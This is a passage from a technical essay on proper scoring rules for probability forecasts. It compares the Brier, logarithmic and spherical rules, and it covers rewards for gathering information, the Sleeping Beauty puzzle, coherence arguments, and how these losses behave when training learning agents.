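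A short derivation explains why the third outcome makes the difference. Let f(q) be the reward when the agent gave probability q to what happened. For two outcomes, Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, show that the best report equals the belief only if

p·f′(p) = (1 − p)·f′(1 − p).

With two outcomes, many functions f satisfy p·f′(p) = (1 − p)·f′(1 − p). If f′(p) = 1 − p, both sides equal p(1 − p), which gives the Brier rule. If f′(p) = 1/p, both sides equal 1, which gives the logarithmic rule. With three outcomes, p·f′(p) has to be the same for all three probabilities in every possible list, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the same probability can appear in lists with different other probabilities, the product has to be the same number at every p. Then f′(p) is a constant divided by p, so f is a logarithm.

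Under a rule that isn't local, an agent can give the right answer a higher probability than a rival did and still get a worse score. Suppose that one student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to the three options in a question, another assigns 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, and the first option is correct. The Brier losses are 0.50 and 0.45, so the second student scores better despite giving the right answer a lower probability, because the first put so much on a single wrong option. The logarithmic losses are 0.69 and 0.80, so under that rule the first student scores better. Bickel expects that students would find the Brier result unfair. He also notes that a teacher can print the logarithmic rule as a single curve of score against probability, which helps people understand how they will be scored. In a graduate course on decision analysis at Stanford University, students assign probabilities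 to four answers for each midterm question, and the instructors grade them by the logarithmic rule.

Locality also connects the logarithmic score to Bayesian updating. Suppose someone trusts two forecasting models equally, and the models gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to what happened. By Bayes' rule, the person should now trust the first model twice as much as the second, and the gap between their logarithmic losses is ln 2. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 would have been equally strong evidence and given the same gap. The Brier gap is 0.32 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. Over a long record, the difference between two models' total logarithmic losses is the logarithm of the factor by which the record should shift trust between them. With more than two outcomes, no other proper rule has this property, which is a strong reason to choose the logarithmic rule for weighting experts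 or models.

The logarithmic rule also separates small probabilities that the Brier rule treats as nearly equal. If an event happens after one agent gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier losses are 0.980 and 0.9998, and their logarithmic losses are 4.6 and 9.2. An agent that believes 1% and reports 0.01% adds about 0.0001 to its expected Brier loss, roughly the same as if it believed 50% and reported 51%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first misreport adds 0.036 to the expected loss, about 180 times as much as the second. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule when the person asking cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, since it gives the forecaster a reason to think hard before reporting an extremely low one. Zhang and Ding call this sensitivity good or bad depending on what one wants to reward. It is plainly good for forecasts of a reactor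 failure, but on a site where people forecast elections for fun, it may let one careless report decide which forecaster wins.

### What the spherical rule offers

The spherical loss lies between 0 and 1 however many outcomes there are, so like the Brier loss it stays finite even when an agent reports 0 for the outcome that occurs. Only the direction of the report matters, so multiplying every number in it by the same positive constant leaves the loss unchanged, and an agent could submit the weights 7, 2 and 1 in place of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This helps if a system produces relative weights that nobody wants to rescale, though the scorer still has to add up the squares of all the weights to find the report's length.

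The spherical rule is a compromise on most other points, and few people advocate it. It is neither neutral nor local, and of the three rules it penalizes errors near 0 and 1 the least. It suits a user who cares mainly about events close to even odds and wants a bounded loss.

### Rewards for finding out more

So far the agent's belief has been fixed, but many agents can improve their beliefs by running a search, doing an experiment or thinking for longer. A proper rule always rewards this, because a better-informed agent expects a lower loss. The reward is the honest loss at the old belief minus the average honest loss at the possible new beliefs.

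Suppose an agent assigns an event probability 0.5 and can read a report that will move this to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Under the Brier rule, reading the report lowers its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.09, so the report is worth 0.16. Under the logarithmic rule it is worth 0.368. Now suppose the event is rare. The agent assigns it probability 0.02, and an inquiry will either raise this to 0.04 or rule the event out. The inquiry is worth 0.0004 under the Brier rule and 0.014 under the logarithmic rule.

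Neyman interprets the expected score lost by misreporting as the value of news, treating the new belief as the true one and the old belief as the report. Under the Brier rule, news is worth the average squared movement of the belief, which is 0.4² in one example and 0.02² in the other. News about the rare event is worth 400 times less than news in the other example under the Brier rule, but only 26 times less under the logarithmic rule.

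Comparing the two rules directly requires a common scale, so Bickel rescales each one to give 0 for a report of equal probabilities and 1 for full confidence in the right answer. On that scale, the large move from 0.5 is worth 0.64 under the Brier rule and 0.53 under the logarithmic rule. The inquiry into the rare event is worth 0.0016 under the Brier rule and 0.020 under the logarithmic rule. If that inquiry takes effort worth 0.01 on this scale, an agent under the logarithmic rule will look into the event and an agent under the Brier rule will not, although both would report their beliefs honestly.

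### The best reward for a single inquiry is a bet

One can also start from the inquiry and search for the proper rule that rewards it most, as Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) do in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*. In their model, the agent and the person paying it share a starting belief, and the agent either makes an effort, which refines its belief, or makes none. They look for the rule that maximizes the gap in expected reward between an agent that made the effort and one that did not. Rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise the payer could strengthen any incentive by multiplying the rewards.

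The solution is a simple bet at odds that are fair under the starting belief. If that belief is 0.5, the agent only says whether the event is more or less likely than not, and it earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that has moved to 0.9 or 0.1 expects 0.9, while an agent that made no effort expects 0.5. The effort is worth 0.4, two and a half times its value under the Brier rule, whose losses have the same range. If the starting belief is 0.02, the agent may stake 1/49 to win 1 if the event happens. At a belief of 0.02 the bet is worth nothing on average. At 0.04 the agent accepts and expects to gain about 0.020, and at 0 it declines. The inquiry is then worth 0.010 on average, about 25 times its value under the Brier rule. (A payment of 1/49 whenever the event does not happen keeps all rewards between 0 and 1 and has no effect on the agent's choice.)

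The dome from the theorem on honest losses explains why a bet does best. News is valuable to the agent because the dome bends, and the limits on the reward also limit the dome's total bend. Bend away from the starting belief adds value only to news that moves the belief past the bend. The optimal rule therefore puts all the bend in a single corner at the starting belief, where any news has some value.

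Like any score based on a single cut-off, the bet is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues regard this as a minor defect, since mixing in any small amount of a strictly proper rule makes the bet strictly proper. A reward made of nine parts bet and one part Brier would still make the effort in the first example worth 0.376. However, it would give only a weak incentive to state the exact number, because a misreport on the right side of the starting belief would reduce the expected reward by a tenth as much as under the Brier rule alone.

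A more serious limitation is that the payer has to know the starting belief. A bet at even odds gives no reward for moving from 0.02 to 0.04 or 0, since the agent would bet against the event in every case. Li and colleagues therefore also ask how well a single rule can do without that knowledge. If the best bet would make the effort worth c, the Brier rule makes it worth at least c², and no rule fixed in advance can guarantee more than 32c². Another rule could still guarantee much more than the Brier rule does, up to 32 times as much. Still, the result means that the Brier rule is a defensible default for a payer who knows little, and that most of its shortfall against the bet comes from not knowing where the agent starts.

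When an agent reports on many things at once, how the payer combines the scores can matter more than the scoring rule. Li and colleagues studied this problem because of peer grading, in which students predict the marks that the teaching staff will give to a classmate's work. Suppose there are ten pass-or-fail items, each a toss-up beforehand, and a careful reading settles each one with probability 1/10. If the student's reward is the average of ten bets, reading raises the expected reward by 0.05. If the student instead picks one item after reading and the staff score only that bet, reading raises it by about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that at least one item is settled. If the number of items grows and reading still settles one on average, the gain from reading shrinks towards zero under averaging, but not when the student picks one item.

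### Rewarding precision

The bet works for a single, known piece of effort, but it rewards continued measurement poorly, because an agent whose belief has moved well away from the starting point gains little from refining it. Neyman's thesis includes a study, done with George Noarov and Matthew Weinberg, of an agent that can keep measuring. Tomorrow someone will flip a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Today the agent may flip the coin as often as it likes, at a fixed price per flip. It then reports a probability of heads for tomorrow's flip and receives its score. Neyman compares this to weather forecasting, where a centre runs five to 100 simulations from slightly different starting conditions. Each run takes computing time, and the share of runs with rain becomes the forecast.

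The choice of rule affects when the agent stops flipping. If the agent has belief p after n flips, the next flip is worth p(1 − p)/(n + 3)² under the Brier rule and roughly 1/(2(n + 3)²) under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic value hardly depends on the belief, so the agent flips about the same number of times whatever the coin's bias. The Brier value is 25 times smaller at a belief of 0.99 than at 0.5, so an agent that stops once a flip is no longer worth its price will flip a nearly fair coin about five times as often as one that lands heads about 99% of the time.

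The best rule depends on how the person asking measures error. Neyman and his co-authors raise the gap between the report and the coin's true chance of heads to some power and look for the rule that minimizes the average. For the first and second powers, a scaled version of the rule from the boosting dome √(p(1 − p)) is close to the best. For the fourth power the logarithmic rule is close to the best, for the sixteenth the Brier rule, and for the 128th the spherical rule. With a high power, the average depends mostly on the largest errors. These mostly occur with nearly fair coins, and the Brier and spherical rules lead the agent to concentrate its flips on those coins. The proof applies when flips are very cheap, but simulations gave the same broad pattern at higher prices.

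The Brier rule penalizes squared error, and it is the right penalty for an agent that already has a belief. But an agent that pays for its own evidence weighs the cost of each coin flip against the reward, and under the Brier rule it stops flipping too early when a coin looks heavily biased. Someone who plans to evaluate such an agent by squared error may therefore get better results by paying it according to a different rule.

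A proper rule does not have to treat "yes" and "no" alike. Gneiting and Raftery cite Robert Winkler's 1994 argument that symmetric rules do not always reward skill appropriately, and they show that any lopsided dome (the curve of expected penalty for an honest forecast) gives an asymmetric proper rule. For an event with a base rate of 2%, a dome that bends most sharply near 0.02 provides much of the same incentive as the bet and still elicits an exact number.

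### Which rule suits which use

| Use | Rule favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest that accepts reports of 0 and 1 | Brier | One bad report cannot ruin a record |
| Measuring the distance between two theories | Brier | The cost is the same whichever theory is true |
| Rare and serious risks | Logarithmic | It separates 1% from 0.01% |
| Weighting experts or models by their record | Logarithmic | Differences in loss match Bayesian updating |
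| Multiple-choice exam with probabilities | Logarithmic | Only the probability of the right answer counts |
| Reports given as relative weights | Spherical | Rescaling the report does not change the loss |
| One inquiry, starting belief known | Bet at that belief, plus a little Brier | Largest reward for the effort |
| One inquiry, starting belief unknown | Brier | Its guarantee is within a factor of 32 of the best |
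| Repeated measurement, small average error wanted | Boosting rule | The agent keeps measuring near 0 and 1 |
| Repeated measurement, large errors most harmful | Brier or spherical | The agent measures most near even odds |
| Training a network that starts far from the truth | Logarithmic | Brier training can be slow when reports are extreme and wrong |
| Confidence score added to a reward for correct answers | Brier or another bounded rule | An unbounded penalty can outweigh being correct |

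## When every proper rule asks for the same report

Under every strictly proper rule, an agent's best report is its belief, as long as the agent can give any report, wants the lowest expected loss and makes a single forecast whose loss counts once. Many scoring schemes instead count some losses more than others, score the same report several times, or score an agent that cannot tell one kind of case from another. The best report may then differ from the belief, but it is still the same under all strictly proper rules. The rules no longer agree when some reports are unavailable to the agent.

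### Losses with different weights

Suppose the loss counts with total weight a when the event happens and total weight b when it does not. The agent then minimizes

a·L(q, 1) + b·L(q, 0) = (a + b)·[a/(a + b)·L(q, 1) + b/(a + b)·L(q, 0)].

The two fractions in the bracket add up to 1, so the bracket is the expected loss of an agent whose belief is a/(a + b). The factor in front does not depend on q. The unique best report is therefore a/(a + b) under any strictly proper rule. Norton (2016), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, proves the same result for several outcomes, where the best report divides each weight by the total. For example, weights of 3, 2 and 1 give reports of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

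In the ordinary case a is p and b is 1 − p. If losses count u times as heavily when the event happens, the odds in the best report are u times the odds in the belief. This can happen when engineers repeat rare cases in training data to give a system enough examples of them. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.02 and the engineers include ten copies of every case where it happened. The weights are then 0.2 and 0.98, and the best report is about 0.17. Dividing the reported odds by ten would correct this, but switching from the Brier rule to the logarithmic rule would not. Rescaling rewards during training can change the weights in a similar way.

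The result also covers an agent that cannot tell certain cases apart. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2 in half of these cases and 0.8 in the other half. The agent has to give the same report for all of them, and the average probability is 0.5, so it reports 0.5 under every strictly proper rule. The rules still differ in how much the agent would gain by telling the cases apart. Its expected loss would fall by 0.09 under the Brier rule and by 0.19 under the logarithmic rule.

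The proof works only if the weights do not depend on the report. If each forecast were weighted in proportion to the reported probability, an agent under the Brier rule could get zero loss by always reporting 0.

Weights that depend on the outcome cause trouble for philosophers who want to justify beliefs by their accuracy. A person may care more about having been right about a storm if the storm comes. If she gives the storm a probability of 0.1 and cares nine times as much about accuracy when it comes, her best report is 0.5, so caring about accuracy in this way would lead her away from her own belief. Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, discusses Levinstein's claim that no strictly proper rule of the usual additive and smooth kind can allow for such differences. Janda argues that the accuracy approach can accommodate them.

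### Sleeping Beauty

The answer to a well-known puzzle depends entirely on the weights. Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday however it lands. If it lands heads, she then sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What probability should she then give to heads?

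The philosopher Adam Elga introduced the problem to a wide audience in 2000 with a short argument for each of two answers, which *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) reprints. In the first, Beauty was sure on Sunday that the coin was fair, and she learns nothing by waking because she knew she would wake, so the answer is 1/2. In the second, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, so the answer is 1/3. Elga defended 1/3, and David Lewis replied in defence of 1/2. Others regard the question as ill-posed.

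Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, approached the problem through the Brier rule. Beauty gives the same report q at every awakening, because nothing distinguishes them. On heads she gives it once, and on tails she gives it twice. If she adds up the losses over awakenings, her expected loss is

½(1 − q)² + ½(q² + q²),

which is lowest at q = 1/3. If she instead averages the losses within each outcome of the coin, the two losses on tails count as one, and the expected loss is

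½(1 − q)² + ½q²,

which is lowest at q = 1/2.

Kierland and Monton did the calculation only for the Brier rule. De Bona (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty: An Accuracy-Based Approach*, extended it to every strictly proper rule, and the weighting result explains why the same reports are best under all of them. Summing gives heads a weight of 1/2 and tails a weight of 1, so the best report is 1/3. Averaging gives each a weight of 1/2, so the best report is 1/2. The table shows each report's expected loss.

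| Rule | Summed, report 1/3 | Summed, report 1/2 | Averaged, report 1/3 | Averaged, report 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| Logarithmic | 0.955 | 1.040 | 0.752 | 0.693 |
| Spherical | 0.382 | 0.439 | 0.329 | 0.293 |

For a given way of counting, the same report does better under every rule, though all the numbers differ, and changing the way of counting reverses the order under all the rules.

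De Bona also considers a series of experiments with a new coin toss each week, where Beauty remembers none of her earlier awakenings. Summing the losses still gives 1/3, and averaging them within each experiment still gives 1/2. But Beauty could also average over all her awakenings in the whole series. With one experiment, this gives 1/2. With two, there are four equally likely sequences of tosses. The average contains only heads losses if both coins land heads, only tails losses if both land tails, and one third heads losses if the coins differ. The weight on heads is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12, which is also the best report. As the series grows longer, the best report falls towards 1/3, again under every strictly proper rule.

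### Which way of counting is right

Kierland and Monton think both ways of counting are permissible. Someone who prefers the sum can say that Beauty should care about being accurate every time she holds an opinion, which happens twice if the coin lands tails. Someone who prefers the average can say that she should care only about the opinion she has now. Since she doesn't know which awakening this is, her best estimate of that opinion's loss is the average over the possible awakenings. If the researchers tell her that it is Monday, only one awakening remains possible for each outcome of the coin, so both counts give 1/2. Lewis's answer in that case was 2/3, which Kierland and Monton find implausible.

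They are less neutral about a variant in which God creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth if the coin lands tails. They prefer the average in this case, because Beauty has no reason to care whether another person's beliefs are accurate. Summing also gives odd results when there are many duplicates. With 999 duplicates, Beauty would have to give heads a probability of about one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives even a small probability to the idea that the world keeps splitting into billions of copies would have to become almost certain of it as time passes.

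Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, ties the choice to a dispute about rational action between causal decision theory, which values an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory, which values it by what it indicates. The difference matters when Beauty bets. Suppose that on Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails, with a few cents added to each bet to make it attractive. If she takes them all, she loses about $5 however the coin lands. On heads she loses $15 and wins back $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice.

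A Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/2 and reasons causally will accept, since each bet on its own looks slightly favourable. If she reasons evidentially, she notices that accepting now means she also accepts at any other awakening. She would then lose $20 on tails, so she declines. Briggs constructs a reversed set of bets that traps a Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/3 and reasons evidentially. The combinations that avoid both traps are 1/3 with causal reasoning and 1/2 with evidential reasoning, and they lead to exactly the same bets.

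Briggs then pairs the scores in the same way. Beauty's accuracy at one awakening does not cause her accuracy at another, so a causal reasoner should count each awakening in full, which gives 1/3. But her accuracy at one awakening is conclusive evidence of her accuracy at the other. An evidential reasoner who summed the losses would count tails too heavily, so she should average, which gives 1/2. Briggs works with the Brier rule and expects the argument to hold for other proper rules, and the weighting result confirms that it does.

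Later work supports the causal part of the pairing more than the evidential part. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer shows that when payoffs add up, a causal reasoner who believes 1/3 always maximizes her overall expected payout, while one who believes 1/2 sometimes does not. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), he constructs bets that guarantee a loss for evidential reasoners in variants of the problem.

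Briggs also gives an argument for 1/3 that doesn't depend on decision theory. It uses Michael Titelbaum's version of the story, in which a friend rolls a die and shows Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday if the roll is odd, or the reverse if it is even. If Beauty wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, even though the colour seems irrelevant to the coin. Three equally likely combinations of coin and die remain, and only one includes heads. Someone who answered 1/2 in the original problem because they update only on facts about the coin and the die must now answer 1/3. Conitzer (2016), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, gives another case where this way of updating leads to beliefs he thinks nobody could reasonably hold.

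The argument from coloured paper applies to averaged scores only if Beauty averages over awakenings that look the same. If she averages over all her awakenings, red and blue, the red awakening counts for half of the average on tails. Heads and tails then have equal weight when she sees red, and her best report is still 1/2.

Recent papers have not settled the matter. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, thinks each side is right about a different question. Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports 1/3, but if she updates her Sunday beliefs in the way she can expect to make them most accurate, she arrives at 1/2. The two answers would normally agree, but they differ here because Beauty is bound to lose information. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, objects that Schwarz's use of average accuracy has very counterintuitive consequences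 in other cases. He also gives a new argument for 1/3. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings before anyone wakes her. While dreaming, she should give probability 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads on Tuesday, which leaves three equally likely combinations, and the coin landed heads in one of them.

No proper rule will settle this dispute, since both sides can use any of them. For an artificial agent, however, the designer of the scoring chooses how to count the losses, deliberately or not, and can fit that choice to the agent's purpose. If every report leads to a separate decision with its own consequences, the designer should add up the losses, and the agent will learn to report 1/3. If the designer scores one randomly chosen awakening from each run, the agent will learn to report 1/2.

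### Reports on several events at once

Proper rules can also agree when an agent's reports conflict. Suppose an agent gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. If the scorer adds the losses on the two reports, the agent would do better to report 0.5 for each, whether or not it rains.

| Rule | Total loss, reports 0.6 and 0.6 | Total loss, reports 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.52 | 0.50 |
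| Logarithmic | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| Spherical | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The totals here are the same whether or not it rains, because one of the two statements is true either way. Joel Predd and five co-authors prove the general result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. A set of reports is coherent if one assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes would produce every report in it. Under any continuous strictly proper rule with losses added over events, each incoherent set has a higher total loss than some particular coherent set, whatever happens. If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every case.

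The proof is easiest to picture for the Brier rule, with the two reports as a point in a square. The coherent points lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the two possible truths are the ends of that diagonal. Suppose an agent at (0.6, 0.6) moves straight to the nearest point on the diagonal, (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared distance to each end falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.02. For other rules, the extra penalty an agent expects from misreporting its beliefs replaces squared distance, and a similar inequality holds. The agent moves to the coherent beliefs under which its old reports would have the smallest expected extra penalty, and its actual penalty falls by at least that amount in every outcome.

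All these rules agree on which sets of reports are defective, but they can disagree about how to repair them. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each proper rule has its own measure of dissimilarity, which determines the coherent alternative. Suppose the agent gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.3. The coherent alternative is 0.8 and 0.2 under the Brier rule, and about 0.82 and 0.18 under the logarithmic rule. Moving to the logarithmic rule's alternative lowers the logarithmic loss from 0.46 to 0.40 if it rains and from 3.51 to 3.43 if it doesn't. But it raises the Brier loss from 1.30 to 1.34 if it doesn't rain. A change that guarantees a lower loss under one proper rule can therefore raise the loss under another.

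Betting gives the same test of coherence. Reports are coherent in the betting sense if no set of bets that uses them as prices guarantees a loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, prove that this definition is equivalent to the one based on scores for a large class of strictly proper rules, including the Brier rule. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) covers conditional reports, such as the probability of rain if the wind turns, where the loss counts only if the wind does turn. Here too, the coherent reports are the same for every bounded, continuous, strictly proper rule.

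### Norton's objection

Some philosophers use this theorem to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. They reason that everyone should want accurate beliefs, and that for any beliefs that break these laws, some alternative that obeys them is more accurate in every possible case. Norton objects that the argument is circular because its defenders chose the scoring rules that give this answer.

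To show this, he replaces the square in the Brier rule with another power, so a report x has a loss of (1 − x)ⁿ on something true and xⁿ on something false. These losses also fall as the report gets closer to the truth, so they look like reasonable measures of accuracy. But suppose an agent gives the same number to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. With n = 2, the best number, meaning the one with the lowest total loss, is 1/3. With n = 3, reporting 0.41 for each has a lower total loss than reporting 1/3, whichever outcome happens. With n = 1.5, the best number is 0.2. Even exponents of 2.01 and 1.99 break the result, because the best reports then add up to about 1.005 and 0.995.

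Norton also reads the weighting result as a sign of bias. If a person's degrees of belief were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a proper rule would reward her for announcing 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1. He considers adding up losses a further assumption. Five losses of 0.1 have the same total as four losses of 0.01 plus one of 0.46, but it isn't obvious that the two sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate.

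James Joyce, a philosopher who developed the accuracy argument, replied in 2009 with two demands. First, nobody should hold beliefs that, judged by those same beliefs, are less accurate than some alternative. Second, a measure of accuracy should at least allow a person to match her beliefs to known chances. If she knows that a die is fair, it must be reasonable for her to give each face a probability of 1/6. Under the rule with n = 3, however, giving each face 0.31 would lower her loss whichever face came up. Since a die or a lottery could have any set of chances, any set of probabilities could be reasonable to hold. Together, the two demands lead to strictly proper rules.

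Norton answers that the second demand already favours probabilities. It requires only that a rule allow every set of probabilities, but a rule that does so excludes any other report. A person who did not already think of belief as probability would have no reason to accept the demand. The die example gives a reason for cases with known chances, where it is hard to see why someone should report 0.31. It is less clear why a rule that suits dice should also govern beliefs when nobody knows the chances, and Norton's objection is strongest there.

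The objection doesn't undermine the ordinary use of scoring rules. Norton considers proper rules appropriate for people who want probabilities from a forecaster or a system. But the objection matters when a test is repeated under different proper rules. If someone shows that incoherent reports lose under the Brier rule and then shows the same under the logarithmic and spherical rules, the second and third results add no independent support, because all three rules belong to a family defined by the property that produces the result.

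### When some reports are unavailable

Suppose an agent has a belief of 0.1 but may report only 0 or 0.25. It can't report its belief, so it has to choose whichever of the two has the better expected score.

| Rule | Expected loss, report 0 | Expected loss, report 0.25 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Spherical | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | infinite | 0.398 | 0.25 |

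The rules can disagree even when no report risks an infinite loss. If the permitted reports are 0.01 and 0.25, then under the Brier rule reporting 0.01 raises the expected loss by 0.0081 and reporting 0.25 raises it by 0.0225, so 0.01 is better. Under the logarithmic rule the increases are 0.144 and 0.072, so 0.25 is better.

The difference comes from the shape of the dome of honest losses. The agent switches from one permitted report to the next at the belief where the dome's tangents at those reports cross. Under the Brier rule, the dome is a parabola, whose tangents always cross halfway between the points where they touch it, so the agent rounds to the nearest permitted report. Under other rules, the tangents can cross elsewhere, so the agent may not choose the nearest report.

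When reports are limited to steps of 0.1, the choice between the Brier and logarithmic rules matters little over most of the range. The switch from reporting 0.1 to reporting 0.2 comes at a belief of 0.15 under the Brier rule and 0.145 under the logarithmic rule. The choice matters more at the ends of the range. An agent under the Brier rule reports 0 for every belief below 0.05, while an agent under the logarithmic rule reports 0 only if it is certain the event won't happen.

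Limiting reports to a range does not make strictly proper rules disagree. Suppose an agent may report anything from 0.05 to 0.95, and it believes 0.99. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected loss rises as the report moves further below the belief, so 0.95 is the best report under every such rule. The rules also agree whenever all the permitted reports lie on one side of the belief. They can disagree only if the agent has to choose between a report that is too low and one that is too high.

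### A model too simple to fit the truth

A learning agent can face such a choice even if nobody restricts its reports, because its own structure ties them together. Consider a medical model that counts warning signs. Patients with one sign have a true risk of 0.02, patients with two signs have a true risk of 0.30, and the two groups are equally common. The model has a single adjustable number t, and it reports t for one sign and 2t for two. No value of t gives both 0.02 and 0.30, so training has to find a compromise. The values of t with the lowest average loss lead to these reports:

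| Rule | Report for one sign (true risk 0.02) | Report for two signs (true risk 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.110 | 0.221 |
| Brier | 0.124 | 0.248 |
| Spherical | 0.130 | 0.261 |

All three models overstate the lower risk and understate the higher one. The logarithmic rule penalizes errors near 0 the most, so its model is the most accurate for patients with one sign. The spherical rule gives relatively more weight to errors nearer the middle, and its model is the most accurate for patients with two signs. If a doctor orders a scan for every patient with a reported risk above 0.12, patients with one sign will get scans under the Brier and spherical models but not under the logarithmic one. More data would not remove the difference, since the table already assumes unlimited data.

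The rules would agree if the model had a separate adjustable number for each group, because it could then report 0.02 and 0.30. They would also agree if the model could not count the signs, because it would then give every patient the same report, and the best one would be the average risk, 0.16. A model that groups patients together can still give the group any report, so the weighting result applies. The rules disagree here because the model distinguishes the groups but cannot set their reports independently.

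Gneiting and Raftery explain that if some setting of a model's parameters matches the true probabilities, training on any strictly proper rule will lead to that setting, given enough data. They suggest choosing a rule that suits the problem. The choice can matter a lot when no setting is correct, as in the medical example. A hospital that uses the model mainly to decide which low-risk patients can safely go home has reason to train it on a rule that heavily penalizes errors in probabilities near 0.

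## Training an agent on its score

A proper rule determines which report has the lowest expected loss, but training has to reach that report from the agent's starting point, using a limited number of noisy outcomes. Engineers do this in two main ways. If the loss varies smoothly with the network's parameters, a program can calculate how the loss changes with each parameter and adjust them all in small steps to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the agent draws an answer or a report at random and receives a reward, and the program makes well-rewarded draws more likely.

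### Following the slope of the loss

A network that answers a yes-or-no question usually computes a number z, called the logit, which can take any value. It then turns z into a probability with the formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a report of 0.5, and a logit of 6.9 gives 0.999. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, so the slope of the expected loss with respect to the logit is the slope with respect to q multiplied by that factor:

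Brier: 2(q − p)·q(1 − q)
Logarithmic: q − p

The slope of the logarithmic loss with respect to q has q(1 − q) in its denominator, so the factor cancels. The factor remains under the Brier and spherical rules, and it is tiny when q is near 0 or 1. The slopes below are for an event with a true probability of 0.5.

| Report q | Brier | Spherical | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
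| 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.400 |
| 0.99 | 0.0097 | 0.0050 | 0.490 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.499 |

At a report of 0.999, the logarithmic slope is about 500 times the Brier slope, while at 0.6 it is only about twice as large. Engineers can't make up for the smaller Brier slope by taking longer steps, because steps 500 times longer would correct the report of 0.999 but push reports near even odds far past their target.

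Suppose the program changes the logit at each step by exactly the slope, starting from a report of 0.999. Under the logarithmic rule, the report falls below 0.6 in 17 steps. Under the Brier rule, the same fall takes about 1,030 steps, and the report stays above 0.99 for the first 910. Both agents would eventually reach 0.5, but if the engineers stop both runs after 100 steps, the logarithmic agent reports 0.50 and the Brier agent reports 0.9989.

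The difference is this large only when an agent is confident and wrong. It also depends on the formula that turns the logit into a probability. If the network produced q directly, the Brier slope would be 2(q − p), which grows with the error.

Slow correction can help if some of the training data is wrong. Suppose an agent rightly reports 0.999, but the event is mistakenly recorded as not having happened. This case has a slope of 0.999 under the logarithmic rule and 0.002 under the Brier rule. *Narrow Decision Models*, which describes a model for routing legal documents, therefore adds the two losses. The logarithmic part is meant to correct confident mistakes quickly, and the bounded Brier part to keep a few mislabelled cases from dominating. *SanSi* trains on the same sum. For questions with an ordered scale, *Narrow Decision Models* replaces the Brier part with the ranked probability score,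 a proper rule that penalizes probability far from the true level more than probability next to it.

A sum of proper losses is proper, but on yes-or-no questions it gives little protection against wrong labels. The slope of the combined loss is

(q − p)·(1 + 2q(1 − q)).

The second factor is 1.5 at even odds and close to 1 near certainty, so a mislabelled case at 0.999 has almost the same slope as under the logarithmic rule alone. The Brier part only increases the influence of cases near even odds, by up to half.

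### Rewarding an answer drawn at random

An agent must know the right answer to follow the slope of the loss, but sometimes it learns only whether its own choice was right. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of an office that sends each court communication to one of its units. The result shows whether the office chose the right unit, but if it didn't, nobody learns which unit was right.

The simplest reinforcement learning method for such cases is called REINFORCE. The agent draws option a with the probability qₐ that it gives to that option, and it receives a reward rₐ. The program then moves the network's numbers in the direction that raises ln qₐ, by an amount proportional to the reward. Averaged over the draws, the movement is

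Σ qₐ·rₐ·∇ln qₐ = Σ rₐ·∇qₐ,

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the network's numbers. The two sides are equal because ∇ln qₐ is ∇qₐ divided by qₐ.

Let cₐ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the reward is cₐ, the average movement simply raises the probability of the right option, which amounts to the improper payment from the start of this report. If the reward is cₐ minus the probability that the agent gave to the drawn option, the average movement is

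Σ (cₐ − qₐ)·∇qₐ = −½·∇Σ (qₐ − cₐ)².

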